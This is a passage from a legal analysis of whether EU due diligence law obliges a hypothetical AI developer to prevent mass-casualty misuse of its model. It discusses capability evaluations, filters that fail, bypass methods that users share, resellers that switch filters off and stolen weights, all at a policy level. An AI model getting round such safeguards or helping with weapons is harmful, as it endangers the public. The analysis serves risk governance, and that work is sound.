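Evidence that a model is capable does not show that anyone wants to use it to kill. For evidence of intent, Anthropic cited the US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, according to which several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic added that access to the most advanced AI could speed these programmes up. This is good evidence that dangerous users exist, but weaker evidence about amateur subscribers, who lack a state laboratory's scientists, equipment and money.

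The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, could help both sides. Hong and colleagues cite it alongside documents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the White House as evidence that companies and governments regard AI-driven biological risk as one of the most important emerging risks to study. They also cite it when arguing that researchers still know too little about whether good test scores lead to better work in a real laboratory.

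*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. It uses the lawyers' phrase when it advises developers to identify a model's "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses", including help with the spread of cyber, chemical or biological weapons. It also advises developers to track important risks that nobody can yet measure, and to take responsibility for a task when they have much better information than others in the supply chain. Between D and the cloud company that resells its model, that responsibility would usually be D's.

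The Berkeley guidance isn't law and doesn't interpret Article 6 or the Directive. A risk manager may call a danger foreseeable on less evidence than a judge would want. But the guidance came out in January 2025, more than four years before the national rules apply, and it is good evidence of what a careful developer would have thought to look for.

### Cyberattacks and the PHP flaws

D tested its model for dangerous biology, so a complainant whose case concerns a cyberattack depends more on evidence from other companies. In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity but not Critical, its top level. In August it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

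OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Anthropic described its September models as having the strongest cyber capabilities it had released, and chose to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. After September, a developer with a comparable model could hardly call large-scale hacking an unforeseeable use, even if its own tests from early summer had been reassuring.

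Breaking into a computer rarely kills anyone unless the attack reaches something people's lives depend on, such as a hospital or a water supply. A Critical rating is therefore strong evidence that the model could help an attacker get in, but much weaker evidence that people would die.

The scare over PHP in October 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such a danger, even afterwards. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites,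 according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

A complainant would stress that general-purpose models helped find critical flaws in software used by most of the web, and that an attacker could have used the same ability. Well-informed organisations also took the danger seriously enough to restrict their own services. The defence would reply that the people using the models were trying to make the software safer, and that the feared wave of attacks had not come. Neither side can show from the outcome whether people exaggerated the danger or the precautions worked. Since the threat was mainly to websites, I would treat the case as fairly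 good evidence that AI-assisted hacking was foreseeable, but poor evidence that mass deaths were.

### Evidence in D's favour

D's best evidence concerns what an attacker needs besides a model. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, yet more than 90% of each group failed to complete the central tasks. D's user would have to find a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention, then turn what they made there into a weapon.

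Developers have started to examine whether machines could take over some of the practical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) cites a test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. A simulation differs greatly from a working laboratory, but D could not assume that the practical obstacles of 2025 would remain in 2029.

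The defence would also argue that the same information is available elsewhere. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, members of the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. If a model gives no more help than a search engine, its developer has little added risk to foresee. But D is badly placed to argue this, because its own tests found that the model gives meaningful help. The other sources may still reduce D's share of the blame for an attack.

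No mass-casualty biological attack carried out with an AI model's help is publicly known, though the parties would have to check this again at the time of the case. This lack of precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few years without an attack can rule out frequent attacks but not rare ones. If such attacks happened once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 19 months from May 2025 to December 2026 would still be about 85%. The chance of seeing none from May 2025 to July 2029 would be about two in three.

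Safeguards may also explain the lack of recorded mass-casualty misuse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. D therefore cannot rely much on the record of better-protected models.

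### The incentive not to test

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models and published the results, which future complainants could quote against them. A rival that ran no tests would have no such results to disclose. If courts treat a published warning as proof of knowledge and consider no other evidence, a cautious lawyer might advise a client to test less or to describe the results as vaguely as possible.

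*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The researchers found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge", so serious safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures. An AI developer could likewise avoid uncomfortable knowledge by running only the tests it expected to pass.

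Companies are responsible for the risks they "should have" identified as well as those they did. By late 2026, it was public knowledge that leading developers considered their models capable of helping with known weapons. A rival with a similar model therefore had reasonably available information about the danger, even if it had not run its own tests.

Showing that other companies didn't test either would not help the rival much. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. This is US negligence law and does not bind European judges, but the reasoning fits the words "should have" well, since testing a model also costs far less than an epidemic.

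Testing can also protect a company, but only if it acts on what it finds. A developer that can show what it tested, found and repaired has most of its defence ready. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field, which suggested that thorough records of this kind can significantly reduce liability.

These replies reduce the incentive without removing it. A complainant needs experts, comparable models and time to prove what a company should have found, but can easily quote a company's own warning. The case against a company that stays silent also relies on what other companies have published. If Anthropic, OpenAI and others stopped publishing, there would be less "reasonably available information" to hold against any company. A court could avoid encouraging them to stop by treating a worrying test result as the point when a company's duty to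 act becomes clear, and by looking for fault in what the company did next.

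## Checking that the company and its activity are covered

The Directive covers only very large companies, so a smaller developer has no duties under it even if it knows its model is dangerous. If the developer is large enough, a complainant also has to connect the danger to an activity the Directive covers. Checking the company's size is mostly arithmetic, but connecting the danger to a covered activity is harder because the legislators deliberately left out much of what happens to a product after its sale.

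### The size thresholds

An EU company falls under the Directive if it has more than 5,000 employees on average and a net worldwide turnover above EUR 1.5 billion. For a company from outside the EU, only turnover within the EU counts, and it must exceed EUR 1.5 billion. In either case, the company must meet the test in two consecutive financial years.

The 2024 text had set the limits at 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) justifies the increase in a recital, on the grounds that the very largest companies have the most influence over their value chains, the greatest impact on human rights and the most resources for due diligence. This reasoning suits AI less well than clothing or coffee, where harm tends to grow with the amount a company buys. An AI laboratory with a few hundred staff may be able to release a model as dangerous as a much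 larger rival's.

In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taming the monster*, the Centre's director, Phil Bloomer, had urged the EU to treat technology as a high-risk sector so that the Directive would also cover medium-sized companies. The legislators did not do so, but the European Commission must report by July 2031 on whether to lower the thresholds again and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach.

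The Directive sets no employee threshold for companies from outside the EU because, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2024), the EU's concept of an employee does not transfer easily to other legal systems. As a result, the Directive covers a US AI laboratory with 2,000 staff and EUR 2 billion of EU turnover, but not a French one with the same staff and turnover.

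A group cannot avoid the Directive by dividing its business among small subsidiaries, because the test also applies to the ultimate parent company, using the group's combined figures. A smaller developer could in theory be covered by a separate rule on franchising and licensing, which requires more than EUR 75 million in royalties and EUR 275 million in turnover. But that rule is meant for businesses like hamburger chains, whose licensees share a common identity and uniform business methods. Companies that license an AI model usually build their own products with it and sell them under their own names.

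### Which AI developers probably qualify

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta almost certainly qualify. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet reported about $100 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta reported well over $30 billion from Europe. Those regions are larger than the EU, but the figures are so far above the threshold that this hardly matters. Microsoft divides its revenue only into US and non-US sales, and roughly half is non-US.

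OpenAI and Anthropic very probably qualify too, though this is an estimate based on their worldwide sales. Assuming EU customers account for 15% of a developer's sales, the developer needs about EUR 10 billion in worldwide sales to reach the threshold. Both companies likely passed that level in 2026.

Mistral, the French developer, is probably not covered. The Directive applies to an EU company only if it meets both the employee and turnover tests, and Mistral has far fewer than 5,000 employees. It could stay below that number, and so outside the Directive, for years, even if its turnover grew very quickly.

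Developers nearer the threshold could face disputes over sales made through other companies. Suppose a US developer has EUR 2 billion of sales to EU users, a third of them through a US cloud company. If the cloud company's payments counted as US revenue, the developer's EU turnover would fall to about EUR 1.33 billion, and the Directive would not apply to it.

### When the duties begin

Member states must adopt their national laws by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. Companies must report publicly on their due diligence starting with financial years that begin in 2030. The European Commission must publish its main guidelines by 26 July 2027, which may answer some of the questions about products and their use.

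The test for non-EU companies involves a delay because it uses turnover from "the financial year preceding the last financial year". On the most natural reading, a US developer with calendar-year accounts would be covered in July 2029 if its EU turnover exceeded the threshold in 2026 and 2027. A newcomer that first exceeded it in 2028 would not be covered until 2031, even if it had released several dangerous models by then.

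A developer probably could not defend itself by pointing out that it had released a model before July 2029. Continuing to sell access after that date would be a current business decision, and the national rules would apply to it.

### Suppliers, distributors and users

The Directive covers harm connected with the operations of a company, its subsidiaries, and the business partners in its chain of activities. The upstream part of this chain leads to the company's product or service, and the downstream part leads from the company towards its customers.

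The upstream part includes the design, manufacture and supply of parts, and the development of the product or service. For an AI developer, it would include the makers of its chips and the operators of its data centres. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a developer would have to examine how its data centre operators and hardware manufacturers treat the environment.

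Upstream partners can also contribute to mass-casualty misuse. If a data centre operator's poor security let a criminal group steal a model, the group could run it without any filters. Because the danger would come partly from a supplier's work, the developer would have to consider it when examining its chain of activities.

The downstream part is much narrower, covering only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Commission's FAQ on the Directive gives the example of a shop that sells a manufacturer's clothes to consumers.

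A person who uses an AI model to plan an attack is not part of this chain. The Directive defines a business partner as an "entity" that has a commercial agreement with the company or performs business operations related to its products. A private subscriber hardly fits that definition. Even if the attacker set up a company to buy access, planning a massacre would not be distribution, transport or storage. A complainant therefore has to look at what the cloud company or D itself did.

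### Whether a hosted model is a product or a service

The downstream part of the chain refers to "a product", and the Council of the European Union explained in a recital that this part should not include downstream partners' activities related to a company's services. The Directive defines neither "product" nor "service". When D hosts its model, it seems to be providing a service, because customers send requests to D's computers and get answers back without receiving any software.

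A complainant could point to the EU's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product even when customers access it through the cloud. The legislators adopted it only a few months after the due diligence law, so they evidently did not think that hosting software in the cloud stopped it from being a product.

That comparison helps but is not conclusive, because a court could reasonably give the word "product" different meanings in the two laws. The liability law had to define products broadly so that people injured by faulty software could claim compensation. The due diligence law distinguishes products from services to limit how far companies must look into other businesses.

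If the model is a product, the next question is whether the cloud company distributes it on D's behalf. The Commission's example of the clothes shop supports the complainant. Most shops buy stock and resell it for their own profit, yet the Commission still treated the shop as part of the manufacturer's chain. A cloud company that offers D's model under D's name and passes part of the price to D is much like that shop. The complainant's case is weaker if the cloud company builds the model into its own program, because it is then using the model to make another product rather than reselling it.

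If the cloud company is D's distributor and switches off one of D's filters, D has to examine this as a possible source of harm in its chain of activities. Switching off the filter counts as distribution, although D's lawyers might argue otherwise, because a distributor's choices about how to supply a product are part of distributing it. A pharmacy's decision to sell a medicine without checking prescriptions would likewise be part of distributing the medicine.

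If the model is a service, the cloud company is probably outside the downstream chain. This would be of limited help to D, because D could still be held responsible for its own decision to sell through a company that removes filters.

### The export-control exclusion

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2022) excluded export-controlled goods from the downstream chain, and the final Directive kept a version of this exclusion. The exclusion applies to weapons and dual-use items once a government has authorised their export.

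D's lawyers might hope to use the exclusion because D's model can help with biological weapons. They would first have to show that the model is subject to the EU's dual-use regulation or to a country's weapons controls, and that a government has authorised its export. The dual-use regulation deals with exports from the EU, but D supplies its model to the EU from the United States. An American export licence would probably not be enough either, because the Council of the European Union explained that the exclusion refers to a member state's export controls.

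Even if D met all these conditions, it would still have to examine its own operations.

### The release decision as an own operation

The Directive does not define "own operations". The term ordinarily covers what a company does itself. For D, this includes training the model, testing it, protecting it from theft, deciding to release it and running it for customers. A complainant would argue that the danger of mass-casualty misuse arises from these acts, and above all from D's decision to release a model whose safeguards it knew to be unreliable.

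Allison-Hope and Pielemeier (2025), in *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of*, defend this reading for technology companies in general. They call it a misperception that the Directive excludes harm from the use of technology. On their account, negotiators invented the chain of activities to reassure European manufacturers, who did not want to be responsible for what other businesses did, so it limits a company's responsibility for its partners' conduct but not for its own.

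The wording of Article 8(1) supports them. Companies must identify harm "arising from their own operations" and from those of their subsidiaries. They must also identify harm from their partners' operations, but only "where related to their chains of activities". This condition therefore applies only to partners.

Allison-Hope and Pielemeier also quote the Commission's FAQ, which deals directly with harm from the use of products and services. The Commission wrote that companies must "identify adverse impacts linked to their own operations" and make the necessary changes, including to the design of their products and services. BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, reads the guidance the same way.

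This guidance is probably the complainant's best evidence, because in it the Commission accepts that harm from a product's use can still be connected with the company's own operations. But it does not bind the courts, and "linked to" is looser than the Directive's "arising from". Allison-Hope and Pielemeier acknowledge that context will determine when use stops being linked to a company's operations. The guidance also predates the 2026 amendment, but that amendment did not change Article 8(1) or Article 10's reference to design and distribution practices.

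D's lawyers have a good argument from the Directive's wording that Article 8(1) does not cover products. The Article mentions only operations. The definition of stakeholders refers to a company's "products, services and operations", and the definition of risk factors also lists operations separately from products and services. Naming both would be unnecessary if operations included products, so the legislators may have meant to leave products out of Article 8(1).

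The complainant can accept that a product is not an operation, because a company's work in designing, testing and releasing one is naturally described as operations. Article 10 confirms this by including design and distribution practices among the parts of a company's business plan, strategies and operations that it may have to change.

### What happened to product use in the negotiations

The drafting history helps D more. The Commission's 2022 proposal referred to a company's whole value chain. One of its recitals called for due diligence to cover harm throughout the "production and use and disposal" of a product, in a company's own operations as well as its value chain. The same wording appears in committee amendments by a member of the European Parliament, in Parltrack's *Activities of Antoni COMÍN I OLIVERES related to 2022/0051(COD)*.

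In November 2022 the governments in the Council of the European Union moved towards a supply-chain approach. The Council told ministers that the new text left out "the phase of the use of the company's products or provision of services". The final recital covers only "the majority" of the life cycle and lists production, distribution, transport and storage. It no longer lists use, even though the sentence still applies to companies' own operations.

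FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, pointed out that neither Parliament's nor the Council's position expressly mentioned product use, although Parliament's did mention sale. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*, campaigners asked the negotiators to cover use "by themselves or others" and to make technology companies consider "potentially nefarious end-uses" before dealing with high-risk clients. D's lawyers would say that campaigners would not have asked for this if the text already covered use.

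The European Parliament also wanted companies to modify or withdraw their own operations, such as products and services, where appropriate. The final Directive does not expressly mention withdrawing a product, but the negotiators kept part of the idea by including design and distribution.

This history shows that the legislators did not want companies to track their products worldwide and supervise every customer. It is weaker evidence that they wanted companies to ignore dangers they had built into a product before selling it. The Council's comment about use came in its explanation of the chain of activities, which concerns business partners. Campaigners' fears are also a poor guide to what the governments intended.

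The deletion from the recital is harder to answer because it was not limited to partners. The best reply is that the recital refers to the stage at which a company's activities generate harm. A car with faulty brakes kills people while they are using it, but the manufacturer created the danger when it designed and sold the car. Similarly, D created part of the danger when it released its model.

D might answer that this makes the deletion pointless, since every product is under its maker's control before anyone uses it. That objection is partly right, and a court should not treat every misuse of a product as harm arising from the maker's operations. But the deletion still makes a difference if a company has to examine its own choices about design, safeguards and release but does not have to monitor what all its customers do. On that reading, D would have a great deal to examine, unlike a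 company that makes ordinary kitchen knives.

Hosted models also fit badly with a separate "use phase". A manufacturer finishes its work on a car before the customer starts to use it, but D's computers produce every answer that a direct customer receives, including those that help to plan an attack. If D calls the model a service to keep its cloud partner out of the chain, D strengthens the argument that it is carrying out its own operations each time the model responds. The final recital still includes the "provision of services".

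Finally, D could object that dangerous AI models are a matter for safety rules such as the EU's AI Act, since under a recital of the 2026 amendment, product safety law and other specific legal obligations fall outside the Directive's scope. But the same recital describes due diligence as complementing those obligations. If another EU law with the same objectives imposed more specific duties on D, that law would prevail only where it conflicted with the Directive.

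The complainant therefore has the better argument on the release decision, though not an overwhelming one. The Commission could strengthen it by repeating its position on product use in the guidelines due in 2027.

### French and German law and the OECD

France's 2017 vigilance law has broader wording. It requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, the environment, and people's health and safety. The plan must cover harm from the company's own activities, the companies it controls, and its established suppliers and subcontractors. Since the law has no list of rights, a complainant would not have to show that a company had "abused" the right to life. They could instead rely on the law's coverage of health, which helping someone start an epidemic plainly endangers.

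The French law does not expressly mention the use of products either, so the complainant would again have to rely on the company's own activities. The law also covers neither D nor Mistral, because it applies only to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries.

Germany's 2021 supply chain act is closer to the Directive in style and less helpful for this problem. It lists prohibitions, many of them about work, such as child labour, forced labour and unsafe workplaces. One, worded very much like the Directive's own example, concerns security guards who injure or kill people because the company failed to instruct or control them. The list has no general entry for the right to life, so a complainant would need the act's catch-all clause, which is limited to conduct that can seriously impair a protected right and is obviously unlawful.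 The act also describes the supply chain as ending with delivery to the final customer.

*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that France and Germany designed these laws for large multinationals in general and that the laws may need some adaptation for technology companies. Since the 2026 amendment, governments may also adjust older due diligence laws such as these to match the Directive, and they have limited freedom to set different rules on how companies identify and prevent harm.

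The European Union lets countries go further with national due diligence rules on specific products, services or situations, and cites emerging risks as a reason. A country could probably use this exception to require extra checks on AI models that can help people make biological weapons, but it could not use it to write separate due diligence rules for the entire AI industry.

The OECD takes the broadest view of product use. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are voluntary standards that governments recommend to companies. As Allison-Hope and Pielemeier quote them, the Guidelines do not generally treat an individual consumer as a business relationship, "although an enterprise can contribute to adverse impacts caused by them". This fits D well, since its user is not a business partner but D may have contributed to what the user does.

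The EU legislators based the Directive's due diligence process on six steps from the OECD's general guidance, so a judge could use OECD guidance to interpret unclear provisions. The OECD also has due diligence guidance specifically for AI. A judge couldn't use either document to restore what the legislators deliberately removed, so both are of limited help on product use. They are more useful for showing that a company can be responsible for its own part in a consumer's act without having to supervise that consumer.

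### Developer D's size and activities

D passes the size check because its EU turnover was EUR 2 billion in two consecutive years, whatever its number of employees. Assuming those are the years that count, D was bound by the national rules when its user began to plan the attack.

The activity check gives different results for different parts of the story.

| Activity | Does the Directive cover it? |
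|---|---|
| D trains, tests and secures the model | Yes, as D's own operations |
| D releases the model and keeps selling access | Probably, as D's own operations |
| A data centre operator stores the model for D | Yes, as upstream activity |
| The cloud company resells access | Only if the model is a product and the company distributes it for D |
| The user plans the attack | No, but D may have to address the danger through its own operations |

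A complainant should focus on D's release of the model and its continuing sale of access. D controlled both, and this argument does not require classifying the model as a product or the attacker as a business partner.

If the attacker bought access through the cloud company, D's link to the attack would be less direct, particularly if the cloud company ran the model on its own computers. But D would still have chosen to supply the model and agreed the terms. The complainant could argue that, before signing the contract, D should have considered whether the cloud company would keep the filters on.

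If D had instead published the model for anyone to download, it would no longer be providing a service, and websites that offered copies without any arrangement with D would not be distributing them on its behalf. But publishing the model would still be D's own operation, so D would have to assess the danger first.

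## Ranking the risk and choosing preventive measures

The Directive probably covers D's decision to release its model, so D must look for harm the release could cause. D will also find risks in buying chips, employing people and storing millions of private conversations. How much it must do about mass-casualty misuse depends partly on how it ranks that risk against the others. The ranking rules suit common problems, such as child labour at a supplier, better than rare disasters.

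### From scoping to prevention

D first uses the scoping exercise to identify the areas of its business where harm is most likely and most severe, then assesses those areas in depth. It may find more impacts than it can fully address at the same time. If so, the European Union requires it to rank them by severity and likelihood, address the most severe and most likely within a reasonable time, and then move on to the others. For each impact, D must take "appropriate measures", a term that covers only measures reasonably available to the company.

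According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 amendment, a company has some flexibility in judging which information is reasonably available, and at the scoping stage it normally doesn't have to question its business partners. The in-depth assessment should produce reliable information about the causes, extent, severity and likelihood of each harm. D also needs to make sure that the staff who do the scoping see its test results, because in a large company they may never have spoken to the model testers.

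The Directive measures severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right, and it gives harm to human life as an example of an impact that is severe by its nature. An attack that kills thousands is severe on every count. Its likelihood is harder to assess, because the chance in any one year may be very small and nobody can measure it well.

If the scoping rule sets two separate conditions, D could leave misuse out of the in-depth assessment because it is unlikely. Even if D assesses misuse in depth, D could still rank it last. The 2026 amendment reduces the legal risk of a low ranking, because authorities may not penalise a company that has ranked its impacts properly merely for not having addressed "a less significant adverse impact".

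A complainant has a good answer on scoping, which identifies areas of the business rather than single harms. The release of the model is one such area, and it also causes harms that are more likely than mass casualties, such as leaks of private data or dangerous medical advice. Those harms would bring the area into the in-depth assessment, where D could hardly ignore the most serious risk it had found in its own tests.

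The recitals that the Council of the EU published in 2024 exclude several considerations from the ranking of risks, including the company's level of involvement in the harm and its potential liability. D therefore can't rank misuse lower on the ground that a stranger would do the killing. D's involvement matters only when it chooses preventive measures.

### Germany's reading and the UN's

When EU governments adopted the 2026 amendment, Germany, supported by the Netherlands, put a statement in the minutes about a narrow provision, Article 8(2a)(c). The statement appears in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under the provision, a company may begin with the areas that involve its direct business partners if harms are "equally likely to occur or equally severe" in several areas. Germany understands these as "cumulative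 requirements", so the harms would have to be equal in both likelihood and severity. It argued that the rest of the Directive always joins the two ideas with "and". It also worried that companies would otherwise have to send suppliers questions about risks that are likely but fairly harmless.

D's lawyers could try to extend this by arguing that likelihood and severity are cumulative everywhere in the Directive, so a severe but very unlikely danger would never reach the top of D's list. But Germany was concerned about the opposite kind of risk, and the provision only decides where a company may start when several areas are tied. A statement in the minutes also doesn't bind anyone, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to interpret laws by such statements when the wording of the law does not reflect them. Even so, a German or Dutch supervisor may well share the view. Germany also asked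 the European Commission to adopt its reading of the provision in the guidance to companies.

Germany claimed support from the UN Guiding Principles, but the UN's own guide to them, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), written in collaboration with John Ruggie, gives severity much more weight. It states that when an impact has low probability but high severity, "the former does not offset the latter". Probability can sometimes help decide the order of work, but low probability alone can't justify giving a severe impact less priority. The company should ask whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards, which is impossible when people die, and start with harms that are very severe or that delay would make irreparable.

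The Directive's recitals give the UN guide some standing by listing it among the guidance available to companies that assess human rights impacts, but they don't make it binding. Article 9 refers to "severity and likelihood" without putting either first. In a paper on due diligence that predates the amendment, the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights wanted companies to focus on "the most severe and the most likely" impacts, wording that also gives neither factor priority.

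The most natural reading is that a company weighs severity and likelihood together, so that great severity can make up for low likelihood. The definition of appropriate measures supports this reading because it requires measures "commensurate to the degree of severity and the likelihood" of the harm. A requirement that varies by degree is hard to reconcile with a cut-off below which a danger no longer counts.

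### Three dangers and three rankings

Suppose D's assessment finds three dangers. Every figure in this example is invented.

| Danger | Chance in a year (invented) | People affected (invented) | Average per year (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour abuses at suppliers | 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 people |
| A privacy breach | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 people |
| Mass-casualty misuse | 0.1% | 10,000 killed | 10 deaths |

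The last column multiplies the chance by the number of people affected. The result for misuse doesn't match any actual year, because nobody dies in 999 years out of 1,000 and 10,000 people die in the remaining one.

To rank the dangers by requiring both criteria, D needs a cut-off for likelihood. Suppose it chooses 10% a year, another invented figure.

| Danger | Ranked by likelihood | Ranked by requiring both | Ranked by severity |
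|---|---|---|---|
| Labour abuses at suppliers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A privacy breach | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mass-casualty misuse | 3 | Below the cut-off | 1 |

Whether the labour abuses or the privacy breach should rank higher is debatable, because the breach affects 500 times as many people but probably does less harm to each. Misuse clearly ranks first if severity decides the order, and clearly ranks last or drops out of the ranking if likelihood is essential.

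If the yearly chance of misuse were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the average would fall from 10 deaths a year to one. Misuse would still top the severity ranking, even at a chance of one in a billion, because an attack would still kill 10,000 people. This is the main weakness of ranking by severity alone, since a company could fill the top of its list with far-fetched disasters while workers at its suppliers were suffering. The company therefore has to test whether a risk is plausible before ranking it, and foreseeability can serve as that test.

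A safeguard that halves the risk doesn't change the severity ranking either, but it prevents an average of five deaths a year if the original chance was 0.1%, and half a death a year if it was 0.01%. D can therefore use the severity ranking to decide where to start, but not how much effort a particular safeguard deserves. D also needs some idea of the probability, and the Directive allows for this by requiring measures to match likelihood as well as severity.

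If D weighs the two together, it has to decide how bad a death is compared with other harms, which the Directive does not specify. With a 0.1% chance, misuse outranks the labour abuses if one death is worse than labour abuses against 120 people (1,200 divided by 10). It outranks the privacy breach if one death is worse than a breach of 20,000 people's privacy. Many people would accept both comparisons, unless the labour abuses were very serious. With a 0.01% chance, the numbers rise to 1,200 and 200,000 people, and if the abuses include forced labour, it is hard to rank misuse first.

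The result is also only as reliable as the estimate of probability, which D has a reason to set low. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, by Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), partly addresses this. It adapts the UN's severity criteria to tests of AI models, and estimates likelihood by combining how often a model produces a harmful answer with how often people use it for that task. A filter that rarely fails can still let through many dangerous answers if enough people ask. Raman and colleagues tried the method on political journalism, where harmful answers are common enough to count. D could count filter failures in the same way, but it would still have to guess how many of the people who got an answer were able and willing to kill.

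D may not need the ranking. Article 9 applies only where it is "not feasible" to deal with all the impacts at once. D's purchasing staff can press suppliers about working conditions while its security engineers protect customer data and its researchers repair the filters. A company with EUR 2 billion in EU turnover would struggle to justify delaying the filter repairs until after the factory inspections. The ranking would matter more if the same specialists had to do two of these jobs, or if one repair used up most of the safety budget.

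### Measures that fit the legal text

Article 10 lists types of preventive measure that a company must take "where relevant". None of them mentions AI, but most of what a careful developer does falls under one of these types or under another article.

| Measure | What D would do | Closest legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Have experts try to get help with weapons from the model | In-depth assessment, Article 8(2)(b) |
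| Access limits | Offer the riskiest functions only to customers it has vetted | Changes to design and distribution, Article 10(2)(d) |
| Protection of model weights | Secure the computers that store the model | Investment in infrastructure, Article 10(2)(c) |
| Staged release | Start with a small group and widen access later | Changes to distribution, Article 10(2)(d) |
| Expert consultation | Ask biosecurity specialists about the danger and the plan | Article 13(4) |
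| Reassessment | Test again when the model or its users' behaviour changes | Article 15 |

In their voluntary guidance, Barrett and colleagues recommend testing with "red teams", people who attack a model as a hostile user would. They want developers to consider the results whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or release. D has done the testing, but it seems to lack a rule that a bad result delays the release.

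Access limits fit D's problem best, because its filters fail against strangers and it could require proof of identity and purpose before anyone uses the model for advanced biology. Students and researchers without a well-known employer may then have trouble getting access, which matters for proportionality, especially if the model is also useful for developing medicines.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them would bypass every access limit. Besides investing in its own security, D can ask the data centre operator for contractual assurances under Article 10(2)(b), and it must then check that the operator keeps them. D can use the same provision with a cloud company that distributes the model for it and might switch off a filter. As a last resort, D must not extend the relationship and must suspend it where the contract allows, unless suspension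 would do manifestly more harm.

A staged release gives D a chance to find weaknesses while few people can exploit them. D would have to decide in advance what it wanted to learn from the small group, such as how often the filters fail against determined users, and wait for the answer before expanding access. If D published the weights, it could not use this method in the same way, because it could not take back the copies.

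The Directive also requires D to consult the people whose rights its products could directly affect when it gathers information and draws up prevention plans. A factory can consult its neighbours, but an engineered disease could affect almost anyone, so D can't effectively consult the potential victims in the ordinary way. In that situation, Article 13(4) requires the company to also consult "experts who can provide credible insights". D should be careful about what it publishes afterwards, since a detailed account of how its filters fail would help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may leave such details out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them.

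The 2026 amendment looks weakest on paper in its rules on reassessment, because companies that once had to review their measures at least every 12 months now have up to five years. A five-year cycle alone would be useless for AI developers, which release new models every few months. But Article 15 also requires a review without undue delay after a significant change, and whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its measures no longer work or that new risks may arise. The 2024 recitals give the launch of new products as an example of a significant change. The United Nations guide adds an example that fits AI even better, in which existing products "start to be used for unintended purposes". If D learned that people were sharing a reliable way around its filters, it would have to review them at once, even if the model had not changed.

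If the measures are complex, D must also write a prevention action plan with deadlines and indicators. A useful indicator would be the share of dangerous requests that get past the filters in a fixed test. The plan should also cover the period before the filters are fixed. Article 10 requires a company to reduce a danger adequately if it can't prevent it immediately, so D could switch off advanced biology answers for unvetted users until the filters improved. Continuing to sell full access in the meantime, as D did, is much harder to defend.

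Other developers face the same attackers, and Article 10(2)(f) requires companies to work with others where relevant, within the limits of competition law. For example, D could warn its competitors about new ways around their filters or fund better tests with them.

### What the duty cannot demand

Since the main duties are obligations of means, D does not have to guarantee that nobody will misuse its model or get past its filters. After an attack, an authority would ask whether D's measures were appropriate when D chose them. A filter that stops most attempts can be part of an appropriate response, provided D has not ignored a better one that was reasonably available.

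The duty also can't require D to read every conversation for signs of a planned massacre. The Directive's Annex lists privacy separately, so such surveillance could itself be an adverse human rights impact. It would also raise problems under data protection law. Automatic checks for a few specific dangers, with a person reviewing the serious alerts, would be easier to justify.

A company may consider the cost of a preventive measure, and it may show that the measure is not reasonably available to it. But under the UN guide, it may not simply compare the price of prevention with what it would expect to pay if held to account.

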